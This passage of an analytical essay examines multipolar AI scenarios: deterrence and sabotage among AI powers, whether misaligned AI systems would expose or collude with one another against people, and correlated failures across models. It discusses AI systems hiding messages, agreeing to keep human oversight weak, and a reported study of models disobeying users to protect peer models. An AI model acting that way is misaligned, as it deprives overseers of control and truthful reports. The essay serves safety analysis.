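| 4 | 94% | 46% |
| 5 | 97% | 64% |

In the earlier example, a state refrained from bidding only if the chance of being stopped was above 83 percent. Here, one rival isn't enough to deter it, and two are barely enough. But adding powers also makes mistaken attacks much more likely, because the number of pairs in which one power watches another rises from 2 with two powers to 20 with five.

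The benefit also depends on each rival acting. If each leaves the job to others half the time, a bidder with four rivals faces only a 76 percent chance of being stopped. Five such powers could therefore deter a bid less well than three that always act.

The powers may also differ in what they have to lose. The United States and China both have large AI projects, which gives each a reason to accept limits on sabotage. Russia has little AI industry to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state in its position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An understanding between the United States and China would do little to prevent such a war.

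### Who did it?

A power that is attacked anonymously has one obvious suspect if there are only two powers, but four if there are five. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, and who gains by punishing the guilty one but loses by punishing an innocent one.

Suppose someone sabotages power A's data centre, and the traces point to power B. Such traces would turn up 80 percent of the time if B did it, and 10 percent of the time if another power did. A can be 89 percent sure that B is guilty if there are two equally likely suspects, but only 73 percent sure if there are four.

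Suppose A loses twice as much by punishing an innocent power as it gains by punishing the guilty one. A should then retaliate only if it is more than two-thirds sure who attacked. The traces make A surer than that when B attacks, so B still has to fear retaliation. But if E becomes three times as likely to attack as each of the others, the same traces make A only 62 percent sure that B did it. B can then attack without being punished, even though nothing about B has changed.

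Baliga and colleagues found that, in their model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others generally look less suspicious and become more aggressive too. This happens because victims can't be sure who attacked them.

Attackers have exploited this. American authorities say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, because North Korea was already a plausible culprit. The wrong suspect may also be in danger. In 1998 the United States initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

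A victim may not realise it has been attacked. Stuxnet disrupted the Iranian plant for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage from within. A developer whose training run kept failing would probably look for a bug first.

Baliga and colleagues show that better methods of investigating attacks can weaken deterrence. Suppose A retaliates whenever it is at least 70 percent sure who attacked. A new method then separates seven cases at 70 percent into two in which A is 95 percent sure and five in which it is only 60 percent sure. A now retaliates in two of the seven cases instead of all seven, so attackers have less to fear. Reducing false alarms, by contrast, always strengthens deterrence in the model.

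A defender also does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. The best policy may be to retaliate less after very ambiguous attacks and to focus on adversaries that threats can influence, who aren't necessarily the most aggressive.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because fear of sabotage can deter a project whoever the saboteur is. That is true of the basic threat, but if mild sabotage is meant to warn a developer that it has crossed a line, the developer needs to know who set that line. With five powers, it may not know whom to negotiate with. Anonymity also protects a saboteur who attacks a harmless project just to get ahead.

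### Arsenals for more than one enemy

Deterring several powers at once also takes more weapons. China was never part of New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. If the United States builds more weapons to deter China and Russia together, each of them will see a larger American arsenal.

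A power can deter its rivals without matching their combined strength if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate against every attacker. Suppose all powers have equal arsenals, and each wants 100 warheads left for every rival even if all its rivals fire everything at it together. The table shows how many warheads each power would need, depending on how many warheads each attacking warhead destroys on average.

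| Powers | None destroyed | 0.2 destroyed per attacking warhead | 0.5 destroyed per attacking warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 125 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 333 | No number is enough |
| 4 | 300 | 750 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | No number is enough |

In the last column, two powers can deter each other with 200 warheads each. With three, any increase that makes one power safe puts the others at risk, so the arms race has no natural end. This is a worst case, since two powers that fired everything at the third would have nothing left to deter each other. But cautious military planners may still prepare for something like it.

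AI that was good at finding hidden weapons would move the powers towards the right of the table, and this would matter more if there were more powers. Fearon expects states to find countermeasures. In a footnote, he cites Andrew Lim's suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He also accepts that measures to protect the ability to retaliate could be dangerous. For example, nobody could call back missiles that were programmed before launch and cut off from further contact to keep them safe from hackers.

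### When one alarm sets off another

In November 1979, computers at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. American fighter planes took off before officers had checked other sensors and found that no missiles were coming.

One power's response to a false alarm can alarm others. Suppose each power has a 1 percent chance per year of a false alarm that makes it prepare for war, and each other power that sees the preparations has a 40 percent chance of preparing too. The yearly chance that a false alarm spreads to at least one other power is then about 0.8 percent with two powers, 1.9 percent with three and 4.3 percent with five.

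More powers could also help correct mistakes. If A wrongly thinks B has attacked, C could tell A that nothing has happened, and A might believe it if C has its own satellites and no reason to protect B. This takes time and a working line of communication. It would also help if C had promised to stay out of the fight, because A might otherwise suspect a trick.

AI could leave too little time for any of this. Mueller notes that the ultimate way to make a threat of retaliation credible is to automate the retaliation. If several powers did this, it would be hard to attack any of them without being punished, but a false alarm could cause real attacks among them before anyone looked at the evidence.

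### Riding out an attack

Frelinger and Mueller propose an alternative to threatening a rival's AI. In their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its own AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and would prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The country wouldn't try to win the AI race or slow it down. The aim would be to avoid disaster during the race and keep as many options open as possible.

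Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is similar, but adds formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, in some fields much sooner than in others, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance.

A defender can survive an attack without knowing who launched it, so a growing number of powers should weaken resilience less than it weakens retaliation. Resilience also gives rivals little to fear. Mueller notes that most measures that protect an AI industry add little offensive power, and that the ability to trace attacks is useful under almost any strategy.

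However, attacks that take few resources are a problem for this approach. If an attempt uses 1 unit of resources and success would bring 100, even a 2 percent chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

Resilience also conflicts with MAIM. Protected projects make everyone safer if superintelligence arrives gradually, but if a sudden leap is possible, the same protection would shield a state making a bid for dominance. Rivals who foresaw this might attack before the protection was complete. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Protection would also make it harder for rivals to stop a project whose developer was losing control of its AI.

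### Guarantees built into chips

Rivals would need threats less if they could verify one another's restraint. But Vaynman and Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because civilian and military AI often look the same. Inspectors would therefore need access to both military and commercial secrets.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explore a possible solution in which each AI chip would come with a small extra processor in an enclosure that protects against tampering. The processor could prove something limited about the chip's work, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the rest. It could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work.

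States could use these chips to cap how much computing power goes into any one model, which would help maintain a balance of power. They could also let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding an operating licence. Aarne and Petrie describe such a mutual veto as a less explosive variant of MAIM. They don't expect states to use it regularly, but it would give states that were behind some leverage to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. Withholding a licence would also do less lasting damage than a missile, and the victim would know who had done it.

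A cap on computing power doesn't stop algorithms from improving, and a state with more chips could use its AI systems to discover better ones faster. A leading state might prefer to promise only that it won't develop anything that undermines others' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals would have reason to refuse, because if an unforeseen weapon appeared later, they might be too far behind to enforce any demands.

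Everyone would also have to trust the chips. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock down if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think this would work best with few blocs, ideally two. Five blocs might need five processors, and a fault or sabotage in any one of them could stop the chip. Letting a majority of processors overrule one that disagrees would solve that problem but would let four blocs act together against the fifth.

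Random testing can catch large-scale cheating. If inspectors examine one chip in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, and more than 99 percent if there are 5,000. But a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. So the hardware is more promising for preventing a secret bid that needs many chips than for keeping dangerous models from spreading.

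### When checking deters and when it invites attack

| | Checking deters when | Checking invites attack when |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Rivals can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary development | They can't tell, and fear that waiting for proof will be fatal |
| Attribution | An attacker expects to be identified | It can hide among several suspects |
| Survival | The victim can still respond after a first blow | One blow could disarm it |
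| Restraint | A power that holds back stays safe and shares in the benefits | Holding back means being dominated |
| Time | People can check an alarm and talk before responding | Systems respond automatically within minutes |
| More powers | Each does its part to stop a bid and helps to correct false alarms | Each leaves the work to others or reacts to the others' alarms |

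## Would the systems check one another or combine against people?

Threats may keep AI powers from attacking one another, but what happened to people would still depend on how those powers acted while at peace. Rivals sometimes cooperate at a weaker party's expense, as Macedon and the Seleucids did when they agreed to divide Egypt's territories.

The danger is greatest with AI systems that act for themselves and have aims that conflict with people's. One proposal is to make such systems supervise one another. Whether this works depends on whether a system can expect to do better by exposing a plot than by joining it.

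### Why rivals might expose one another

One hopeful argument treats misaligned AI systems as contestants in a battle royale, a fight that only one can survive:

1. A system whose aims conflict with people's will probably have aims that conflict with other systems' too.
2. If those aims have no upper limit, each system wants all the resources there are, so every other system is a threat to it.
3. Exposing another system's plot removes a competitor and makes people trust the informer more.
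4. A plot that needs several systems will therefore fail, because one of them will report it.

A system that wants to fill the world with paperclips can't share it forever with one that wants to fill it with pencils. Two versions of the same model may also be rivals if the developer changed the model's goals between versions. And a system whose goal requires living people would have to stop another whose plan would kill them.

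The same argument implies that some systems would attack too early. Suppose a system has to defeat people first and then its rivals, and all N systems are equally likely to win the second fight. If its chance of defeating people is p, its overall chance of winning is p/N. With p at 1 percent and four systems, that is 0.25 percent. If p doubles every year and the number of systems stays at four, waiting five years raises the overall chance to 8 percent. But if p grows by only 50 percent a year while the number of systems doubles every year, waiting five years lowers it to about 0.06 percent. In that case, the system does best to attack at once, however poor its odds.

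A lasting group of three to five systems could make people less safe by giving them fewer warnings. People would notice a series of failed attacks and could respond, but each system in a lasting group could hide its aims until it was strong.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that people could get trustworthy answers from very capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. Several different systems would propose answers, and others would look for errors and deception. One honest critic could expose a deception, so every critic would have to take part in it. This case against collusion relies more on how people design the setup than on hostility between the systems. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts the argument, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was already urging its publication around 1990.

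Each additional member can make a plot riskier to join, because any member might report it. Suppose each member ends up with 50 units if the plot succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a system that exposes the plot ends up with 25. Joining makes sense only if the plot has a better than even chance of success. If exposure is the only risk, and each of the other members has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting the plot, it succeeds 80 percent of the time with two members, 64 percent with three, 51 percent with four and 41 percent with five. A system would therefore join a plot of up to four but expose a plot of five. Suspicion adds to the risk, because a member that expects the others to report has more reason to report first.

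This protects people only if the plot needs all five systems. If three could succeed on their own, they could leave out the two they trusted least and would only have to hide the plot from them.

### Why they might combine instead

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, argues that systems could be hostile to one another and still ally against people:

1. Every misaligned system would gain if people could no longer shut it down or withhold resources from it.
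2. The systems can divide what people now control, even if each would rather have all of it.
3. They can negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than any of them can with people.
4. The bargains they reach will therefore come at people's expense.

Both arguments accept that the systems are rivals, but they disagree about whether that rivalry outweighs what the systems could gain by combining against people. Suppose people control 60 units of resources and systems A and B control 20 each. If A and B take everything people have and split it evenly, each ends up with 50. If A instead helps people against B and gets half of B's resources, A ends up with 30. A gains more by joining B because people have more resources to take.

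If A expects its alliance with B to end in a fight over all 100 units, and has a 30 percent chance of winning, the alliance is worth only 30 units, no more than siding with people. A system that is falling behind its partner therefore has a reason to help people keep some power, but it will do so only if it expects them to honor their agreement once that partner is gone.

The systems might reach an agreement by making binding promises or merging, as discussed earlier, or by hiding messages in ordinary text or computer code. Very good reasoners might coordinate without any messages, as copies of one model sometimes could, but this is the most speculative possibility for systems that differ.

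Ruthenis's main point does not depend on any of these methods. Two empires that want the same country may hate each other far more than they dislike its inhabitants, but their diplomats meet all the time and know each other's history. The inhabitants can make an offer to one empire, which may then use that offer to get better terms from the other. People would have much the same problem if AI systems exchanged thousands of messages in the time it took people to hold one meeting.

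History doesn't always support this picture. Colonial powers often fought each other, and some of the people they threatened used those rivalries to their advantage. From 1701 the Iroquois Confederacy stayed officially neutral between Britain and France, and for decades it got trade and gifts from both. This worked while there were two rivals who each wanted something from the Iroquois, but the Confederacy's position became much weaker after Britain conquered French Canada in 1760.

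Critics of Drexler's approach add that systems much cleverer than their designers would find ways to cooperate that nobody had foreseen. That is a good reason not to rely on any single safeguard. But even a very clever system can't act on information it doesn't have, and cleverness alone doesn't make its partners' promises reliable.

### How three rivals divided Poland

Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth among themselves. Prussia had fought both of the others in the Seven Years' War only a decade before the first partition. By 1771 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was threatening to fight rather than let Russia expand along the Danube. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia would limit its demands on the Ottomans and all three powers would take land from Poland, which was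 too weak to resist. Poland lost about 30 percent of its territory in the first partition.

Poland then tried to use one rival against another. In 1790 it signed a defensive alliance with Prussia, and in 1791 it adopted a constitution meant to strengthen its government. Russia invaded the following year. Prussia refused to honour the alliance, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more of Poland. After a Polish uprising in 1794, the three powers took the rest.

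In 1764, well before anyone took Polish land, Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve Poland's old constitution, under which a single member of parliament could block legislation. AI systems might similarly find it easy to agree to keep human oversight weak, years before any of them was ready to seize anything.

The partitions of Poland fit Ruthenis's argument well, because three powers that distrusted one another still divided a fourth. The three remained rivals. Austria and Prussia fought a short war over Bavaria in 1778–79, and Austria got nothing from the second partition.

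The comparison is weaker in other ways. The three powers could survive without Poland, while AI systems would at first depend on people to make their chips and keep the electricity running. The powers could also divide Poland's land among themselves, but if one AI system destroyed people's ability to shut systems down, all the others would benefit too. The systems wouldn't need to agree on borders, but each would prefer that another took the risk of trying, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

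Poland is also an extreme case. The Ottoman Empire was weak for much of the nineteenth century but survived into the twentieth, partly because the great powers could not agree on how to divide it. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War to stop it from gaining too much. A weak party seems to be in most danger when its stronger neighbours can divide it in a way that suits them all. This is a concern here because chips and data centres are easy to count and divide.

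### Do more rivals collude less?

Economists have directly tested the effect of the number of competitors, using markets instead of wars. Sellers are rivals, but together they profit from high prices at their customers' expense, so customers are in roughly the position people would be in if there were several advanced AI systems. In a typical experiment, each participant runs a firm and earns money according to its profits. Collusion is tacit if the firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

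In many of these markets, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) sets the price at 100 minus total output, with a cost of 1 per unit. Four firms earn the most together if each produces about 12 units and earns 613. But if the other three keep to that output, one firm can earn 957 by producing 31 units. In the usual competitive benchmark, no firm can gain by changing only its own output. Here, that means each firm produces about 20 units and earns 392.

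Cheating becomes more attractive as the number of firms grows. In this market, a firm that cheats on a group of n firms earns (n + 1)²/4n times as much as it would by cooperating. That is about 13 percent more with two firms, 33 percent with three, 56 percent with four and 80 percent with five.

Behaviour in laboratory experiments roughly follows this pattern. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) reported that two firms colluded to some extent, three produced about the benchmark amount, and four or five did not collude. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier results with two new experiments with 368 participants. They found that collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. Earlier research had been unable to confirm the second drop.

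Most of these experiments were short, but AI systems might have much longer to learn to cooperate. Oechssler and colleagues ran markets for 1,200 rounds of about four seconds each. Participants could see their rivals' output and profits but didn't know the formula behind them. Three of the six two-firm markets settled into collusion. None of the six four-firm markets did, although one came close around round 800 before becoming competitive again. In an earlier experiment of the same length, by Friedman and colleagues, groups of three moved towards collusion. If four firms are enough to prevent silent collusion and three aren't, having four AI systems rather than three could matter a great deal.

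The number of firms itself may not be the cause. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, changed the profit formula so that the temptation to cheat was the same for two, three and four firms. They also relabelled the choices so that the important ones didn't fall on round numbers. Without these changes, two firms produced 2 percent more than the benchmark and four produced 30 percent more. With them, average output was within about 2 percent of the benchmark for every group size.

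Each of their markets lasted only 20 rounds, so the number of firms might still matter over a longer period. But their result is a reason not to assume that four is enough to prevent collusion. Adding a fourth AI system would help if it gave each system more to gain by abandoning a plot. If a successful plot offered every member a galaxy's worth of resources, a fourth member might change very little.

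### What happens when rivals can talk

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, studied markets in which the firm with the lowest price sells to everyone, and firms that tie for the lowest price split the customers. Firms could set any price from 0 to 100 and had no production costs. Groups first played without communicating. Later they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round, though nothing forced them to keep their promises.

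| Firms | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Firms charged higher prices in all 24 markets when they could talk, and groups of four gained the most. Pairs had already colluded to some extent without talking, so they had less to gain. Groups of six or eight found it harder to maintain agreements even when they could talk. The experiment had no groups of three or five and only six markets of each size, so it can't show exactly which group size gains the most from talking.

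Standard theory doesn't predict such a large effect. A firm that undercuts the others wins the whole market for one round, while a firm that cooperates gets 1/n of the market in every round. If firms respond to undercutting by competing forever, cooperation is at least as profitable when the chance of another round is at least (n − 1)/n, which is 75 percent for four firms and 80 percent for five. Promises that nobody can enforce don't change this condition. After the twentieth round, the chance of another was about 83 percent, so even silent groups of four had a reason to cooperate. They mostly failed because they had no good way to settle on a price and reassure one another. AI systems that expected to deal with one another for years would easily meet the condition, and they too could use talk to reach an agreement and reassure one another.

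Four firms that talked kept prices much higher than two that didn't, so results from markets where firms didn't communicate are a poor guide to AI systems that can. To get the benefit of having four systems instead of two, people might have to prevent the systems from communicating, including through hidden messages in the work they exchange.

Cutting off communication later may not be enough. In the same experiment, some groups of four talked during the first part but could not during the second. Their average price in the silent part was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. The groups varied widely, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that a shared understanding can outlast the conversation that produced it.

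The groups that could talk also had a weakness that people might exploit. Once their price fell below 99, they rarely raised it back to 100 in the next round, even though they could still discuss it. A single betrayal can do lasting damage to an alliance, so people may need only one system to defect at the right time.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Programs can collude without anyone intending it. In simulations published in 2020, Calvano and others had simple learning programs set prices against one another. Each program kept a table of how well different prices had worked in different situations and updated it by trial and error. The programs learned to collude, although the researchers hadn't told them to and had given them no way to communicate.

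Two pricing programs earned 85 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would make above the competitive level, three earned 64 percent and four earned 56 percent. Collusion fell as programs were added, but more slowly than it usually does among people. When the researchers forced one of two programs to cut its price, the other cut its own prices in response. Both then gradually returned to high prices, usually within about seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the response made the original cut unprofitable.

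These programs are hard to compare with people when the two play in different markets. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) put both in the same one. Pairs of programs colluded more than pairs that included a person. Results were less predictable with three sellers. Markets with one program and two people were more competitive than markets with three people, but as more sellers used programs, prices could rise above those in all-human markets, especially if the people were inexperienced. Mixing different kinds of decision-maker might therefore help to keep AI systems from colluding, although the benefit could disappear as AI made more of the decisions.

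Something similar has happened outside the laboratory, at German petrol stations. Werner cites research by Assad and colleagues that found higher margins in local markets with two or three sellers once competing sellers used pricing algorithms.

Language models can collude on prices as well. In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on models such as GPT-4 set prices. Pairs of these agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Newer models are better at planning and at predicting what others will do, and both skills help with collusion.

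Setting a price is much simpler than overthrowing human control. These programs could also try again thousands of times after a mistake, while a plot against people might allow only one attempt. The experiments are more relevant to slower forms of harm, in which systems learn over many small interactions not to challenge one another, without making a secret agreement that an investigator could find.

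### Checks can fail without collusion

Some AI models may protect one another even when they have nothing to gain from it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all the models it evaluated, from American and Chinese developers, sometimes disobeyed their users' instructions in order to protect another model, although nobody had asked them to protect it.

Systems can also fail to check one another because each leaves the job to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to single AI agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and had the same goal.

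One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both for the patients in the test, because catching 95 percent of cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

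The teams' programs were less safe. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, their sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs. With the two next most capable models, the difference was about 35 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they discovered fewer failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they discovered. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a common explanation for why bystanders fail to help in an emergency.

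The evidence from the second task, a program that recommends news articles, is weaker. Mythos Preview's teams did only about 3 points worse than its single agents, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the results. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

More checking didn't reliably solve the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review one another's work, sometimes with explicit instructions to look for safety problems, and in another version gave them a group chat. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole project and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with the authority to change anyone's work.

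The experiment used teams of copies working for one employer, and all the models came from Anthropic, so the results may not apply to rival AI powers. Rivals have more reason to look for one another's faults, but they may also assume that someone else is watching a particular danger. Unlike the agents in the experiment, they have no manager to appoint a safety lead, so people would have to appoint one while they still had the authority.

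### What would favour checking?

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. The first three columns of the table summarise them, and the last column applies them to three to five AI systems that act for themselves.

| | Collusion is easier if | Checking is easier if | Three to five AI powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | There are few systems | There are many | Few |
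| Defectors | Some systems can succeed without the rest | One defector is enough to ruin the plan | Depends on how strong each one is |
| Similarity | They share histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | Similar training, perhaps different aims |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information flows only through narrow channels | Hard to restrict |
| Repetition | They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decision stands alone and others see little of it | Repeated and partly visible |
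| Shared knowledge | All of them know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation | Probably well informed |

A handful of AI powers would meet most of the conditions for collusion. This doesn't refute Drexler, who had in mind systems that people build, arrange and limit for particular tasks. A developer can run a critic that sees one answer at a time and remembers nothing between answers, but nobody could impose those limits on a system as powerful as a state. The argument that AI systems would check one another is therefore much stronger for systems inside human institutions than for independent AI powers, and people would need to set up the checks before the systems became independent.

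Differences between the systems would help most if at least one was on people's side, because it would report a plot without needing a reward. But systems trained in similar ways may share flaws, so a second model from the same developer might add little protection.

Rewards could make the other systems more likely to report too. Competition authorities use this method against cartels. The United States Justice Department offers immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member that confesses. In the 1990s, several manufacturers fixed the prices of vitamins around the world. One of them, the French company Rhône-Poulenc, cooperated in return for immunity, and in 1999 its Swiss rival Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay a fine of $500 million.

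In the earlier example, a system that exposed a plot ended up with 25 units and was willing to join plots of up to four. If people raised the reward so that it ended up with 35, a plot would need a better than 70 percent chance of success to be worth joining, so only plots of two would remain attractive. But the system has to believe it will get the reward. A misaligned system that expects people to retrain it as soon as they have dealt with its rivals has little reason to help people.

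Rewarding systems for exposing plots also gives them a reason to invent plots. A system could plant evidence against a rival, and people who couldn't follow either system's reasoning might punish the wrong one. Rewards are safest for accusations that people can check themselves, such as a claim that a rival has copied its own weights to a particular server.

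## Would one system, or very many, be safer?

People's safety may depend on whether at least one powerful AI system is on their side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that this is more likely when there are more systems. Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its aims are compatible with people's. If one system ends up with all the power, people have a 10 percent chance of being safe. If a large number of systems share the power, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people will have powerful advocates.

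Having even a few systems raises the chance that at least one is aligned, as long as one system's alignment doesn't depend on another's. If each system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of N is aligned is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, or 27 percent for three systems, 41 percent for five and 88 percent for twenty.

The argument reverses if one hostile system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose developers get much better at alignment, so that each system has a 90 percent chance of being aligned. The chance that none is hostile is then 90 percent for one system, 73 percent for three, 59 percent for five and 12 percent for twenty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that losing control of even one such system could be a catastrophe for humanity.

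Reality may lie between these extremes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people could survive if a "critical mass" of systems were aligned. The table also includes a simple version, in which people are safe if more than half of the systems are aligned. Each cell gives the chance that people are safe.

| Systems | One aligned system protects everyone (10% aligned) | One hostile system destroys everything (90% aligned) | The majority decides (10% aligned) | The majority decides (90% aligned) |
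|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% | 3% | 97% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% | 1% | 99% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

When the majority decides, adding systems makes the likelier result nearly certain, whether it is good or bad.

Suppose it is equally likely that one aligned system can protect everyone or that one hostile system can destroy everything. If each system independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance of safety rises from 10 percent with one system to 20 percent with five and 44 percent with twenty. If each has a 90 percent chance, it falls from 90 percent with one system to 80 percent with five and 56 percent with twenty. Adding systems therefore improves safety when each is unlikely to be aligned, but reduces it when each is likely to be.

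The chance of having at least one aligned system also overstates what people gain, because that system may be much weaker than the others combined. If each system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, aligned systems hold a tenth of the power on average, however many systems there are. With one system, people have either all of the power on their side or none of it, while with a very large number they can be fairly sure of having about a tenth.

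A tenth might be enough against hacking, if an aligned system can find software flaws and share the repairs with everyone. It is probably not enough against an engineered disease, because a single release could infect people everywhere.

Another reason Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give for hope is that people could be useful coalition members, as small states sometimes are. But they accept that people could become civilian casualties of a long conflict among the systems, even if many were aligned.

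### Do different developers' models fail together?

These figures hold only if each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If developers all used the same flawed training method, five systems might all be aligned or all be hostile. The chance that at least one was aligned would then stay at 10 percent in the first example, and the chance that none was hostile would stay at 90 percent in the second, the same as for a single system.

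Partial dependence has a smaller effect in the same direction. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all five systems turn out the same way, and that otherwise each turns out independently. The chance of at least one aligned system is then 25 percent instead of 41 percent, and the chance of no hostile system is 75 percent instead of 59 percent.

Nobody can yet measure how similar the aims of such systems would be, but researchers have measured how often models from different developers make the same mistakes.

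Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined 130 language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on about 81 percent of the questions by chance, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond chance. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

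*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. When two of the 71 models in one of its datasets were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if wrong answers were picked at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

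Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of twenty employers interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. An applicant's chance of getting at least one interview was then about the same as it would have been with five or six independent employers.

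If the errors of N models have an average correlation of r, a standard formula shows that averaging their answers is equivalent to averaging those of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Three models with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 1.3. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

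*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a somewhat lower correlation, 0.59. At that level, thirty different models would still be worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including leading models of the time. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent of the total, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. But even a rare flaw would defeat a plan to have the systems protect people from one another if it affected every system at once.

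Shared flaws also make models worse at judging each other. Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and the graders were more lenient toward models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, a more capable model from a different company.

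This problem predates language models. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write different versions of the same program. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such versions failed together, contrary to the assumption that their faults would be independent.

Real differences between AI systems help keep them from failing together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models using a compression program, which can shrink two texts together more if they share patterns. Shared failures beyond chance were 48 percent lower among the pairs whose writing differed most than among the most similar pairs. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

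*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes similar results for software written by AI. Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The gain depended heavily on which models they combined, and the fact that models came from different companies was weak evidence that they would fail differently.

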